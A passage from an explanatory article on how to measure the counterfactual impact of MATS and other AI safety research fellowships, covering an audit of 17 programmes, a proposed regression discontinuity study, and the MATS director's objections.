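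This suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% is weak evidence for it, because people will also work unpaid for something they value highly and can't get elsewhere. A student who believed MATS was their only chance to work with a leading researcher would have said yes, and so would a student who was certain to succeed without it, even though MATS would matter much more to the first.

Willingness to attend MATS without the stipend also depends on money. Someone with savings can afford three months without pay, and alumni who said they would have attended without the stipend might still have expected the housing and meals that several of them praised. Motivation doesn't guarantee a job either, and one alumnus had spent years applying for safety positions. 70% of respondents did not say they would have attended without the stipend.

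Kidd says that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, so the selection effect is likely to be real. A group chosen that way would do better than average even if the programme had no effect on them.

### Would the employer have hired someone as good?

When an alumnus gets a job at a safety organisation, what MATS added to the field depends on whether the alumnus would have got such a job anyway and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If either is true, MATS has mostly changed who does the work.

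The numbers below are invented, to show how far apart a placement rate and a real addition can be.

| Invented outcomes for 100 alumni | People |
|---|---|
| Working in AI safety after the programme | 80 |
| Of these, would have got a similar job anyway | 50 |
| Got the job because of MATS, but the employer had an equally good alternative | 20 |
| Got the job because of MATS, and the employer had no equally good alternative | 10 |

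In this example the programme could truthfully advertise that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, while adding only ten people to the field. The gain could be larger than ten, because some of the 20 runners-up might have taken other safety jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty.

The example also leaves out speed. If MATS got the other 50 people into their jobs six months sooner, and those jobs would otherwise have stood empty, the field gained 25 years of work. Over three years, the ten additional people would contribute 30 years. So a programme that mostly speeds people up could be worth nearly as much as one that recruits people who would never have joined the field, especially if there isn't much time left before AI becomes very powerful.

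Founders and independent researchers don't fit the example well, because they don't take a vacancy that someone else could have filled. They may compete with others for grants, but a founder can also create jobs. One commenter on the audit pointed out that many jobs in AI safety are new, which makes it harder to work out what would have happened without the programme.

How easily employers could replace MATS alumni depends on which kinds of people the field lacks. A review of about three years of posts on hiring found that AI safety had strong programmes for producing junior technical researchers but lacked senior people who could mentor them. It estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. With that many graduates, a typical employer should have several candidates for a junior post. However, one advocate of these programmes reports that key institutions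 compete ruthlessly for a small pool of people who are qualified, productive and familiar with the problems.

Both could be true if there are many applicants but few very good ones. The gap between an employer's first and second choice then matters more than the number of applicants. Employers could say how large that gap is, and the auditor suggested asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the chosen candidate hadn't applied. MATS has interviewed employers about the talent they need, but described the result as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

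### What the audit found

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison group, followed up rejected applicants or assigned places at random. Those that discussed what participants would have done without the programme relied on asking them. Only two, including MATS, gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. The auditor used AI for the first search and then checked every figure against the live pages.

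By these standards MATS did comparatively well, and the auditor called it one of the most transparent of the 17 programmes. The auditor criticised MATS for running a survey with no comparison group and for merging "possibly" and "probably" into one figure for publications. The auditor was harsher about the field as a whole, which had spent at least $70 million on such programmes and which the auditor described as "moving blind".

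Chris Clay, who compiled over 600 alumni profiles for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, had already been looking for collaborators to analyse counterfactual impact. The auditor found no sign that anyone had since done this analysis.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

The auditor proposed regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. When a programme has far more good applicants than places, the two groups are probably very similar. If those just above go on to do much better, the programme is the likely reason.

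For MATS, the study would work roughly as follows:

1. Decide what counts as success before looking at any results. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Take the scores that applicants received in a past round, and find the score that separated those admitted from those rejected.
3. Look up what people on both sides are doing now. LinkedIn and conference proceedings would cover much of this without a survey. Ideally, the person who judges the outcomes wouldn't know who had been admitted.
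4. Plot success against application score, fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it, and measure the jump between the two lines at the cutoff.

If *Y* is the outcome and *c* is the cutoff score, the estimated effect is

effect at *c* = (average *Y* just above *c*) − (average *Y* just below *c*).

For example, if 70% of people just above the cutoff were working in AI safety and 55% of people just below it were, the estimate would be 15 percentage points. Applicants with higher scores may do better anyway, so the fitted lines account for any gradual rise with score, and the estimate is the jump at the cutoff.

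Researchers have used this design to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator, which also choose from a ranked list of applicants. The design needs selection to be imprecise near the cutoff, and the evidence suggests that it is. When one senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again, the average rating barely moved, but individual ratings changed a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who had done best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Similarly, a student group found no evidence after two years that its interview scores predicted who would stay engaged (*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive*). That was a student fellowship in effective altruism, so it is only loosely comparable with a research programme.

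Small samples are the most serious practical difficulty. With 30 people on each side of the line, the 15-point difference in the example would have a margin of error of about 24 points either way, making it indistinguishable from no effect. With 300 on each side, the margin would fall to about 8 points. Fitting the lines would require even more people. The auditor therefore preferred to pool data from several programmes, although the result would be less specific to MATS.

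Rejection can also change what people do. The Yale group suspected that people it turned down became less willing to get involved. If near-miss applicants to MATS gave up on AI safety because they were rejected, the comparison would overstate how much MATS helped. It could also understate the effect, because near-miss applicants might join a rival fellowship or get into MATS the following year. The study would then be comparing MATS with the next best programme, which is useful but a much harder test than comparing it with nothing.

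Finally, the estimate would apply only to people near the cutoff. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that its cohorts of about 15 exist mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The study would not compare those three with anyone similar. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the largest difference to people near the cutoff.

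That reply is more convincing for jobs than for new organisations. An outstanding applicant would probably find work without MATS, but might never meet the right co-founders. If MATS's largest effect was to bring the founders of Apollo together, a study of marginal applicants would not detect it. The method is best suited to a narrower decision that funders often face, such as whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60.

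### Kidd's replies

Kidd objected to the standard, saying that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the sole reason they are hired, though he thought it was in many cases. He also argued that the best applicants would presumably go straight to a full-time job at a safety organisation if they could, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige. This shows that most of them had no better offer at the time, but not how long they would have waited for one.

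The auditor pointed out that the date of a person's first safety job is easy to observe, so a study could check whether admitted applicants got one sooner than near-misses did. If Kidd's account is right, the two groups might differ only a little in how many people eventually enter the field, but a lot in how soon they do.

A commenter with experience in global health wanted MATS to go further and hold a lottery for places among its best applicants in a single round. A randomised trial of this kind would remove most doubts about selection. Kidd gave several reasons against it:

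- **Urgency:** He expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts and a slightly weaker one could do lasting harm.
- **Mentors:** They volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best ones want only the best applicants. Kidd called them MATS's main client and said that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows.
- **Delay:** The most important results, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

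These objections to a lottery are fair, but they mostly don't apply to the auditor's proposal. As the auditor replied, a retrospective study randomises no one and doesn't require mentors to accept anybody they didn't choose. The delay has also already passed for the early cohorts, because MATS has taken open applications since Summer 2022.

Kidd's point about mentors does create a different problem for the retrospective study. If each mentor makes their own choices, there is no single cutoff. An applicant could narrowly miss a place with one mentor and have no chance with another. MATS could compare the lowest-ranked applicant each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked one they turned down and combine the results, but only if it kept the rankings.

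Another risk is that a programme runs such a study privately and publishes it only if the result is flattering. A commenter raised this about MATS, noting that an AI model could now do most of the work involved in such a study. The best protection is to publish the definitions and the planned analysis before anyone sees the data.

### Evaluations that outsiders can't see

Kidd also said that MATS's funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had done several highly detailed internal investigations of the programme's impact. It has never published them. He thought they might be better than an independent study, because judging AI safety work takes expertise that few evaluators have. People in the field disagree even about whether some well-known techniques have made AI safer, so counting papers and jobs could be misleading.

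Others replied that finding the best available grant, which is a grantmaker's task, is different from measuring what a programme caused. They also wanted the investigations published so that applicants, other donors and other programmes could learn from them. Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better, and said he would fund an evaluator for the whole field if that weren't a conflict of interest. The investigations suggest that MATS's main funder has examined the question carefully, but they can't support any particular estimate without the methods and results.

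One commenter suggested that part of the selection effect is a benefit. Employers with little time to recruit can treat a place at MATS as a sign of quality, which saves them the work of finding and testing candidates. The auditor agreed, and said programmes might save the field a good deal of effort even if they caused no additional placements. Hiring managers could estimate this saving. But the benefit comes mainly from the admissions process, and MATS could provide some of it without three months of housing, stipends and mentoring.

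ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort. Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, which had apparently not come out by early December 2026. He did not say whether it would include rejected applicants.
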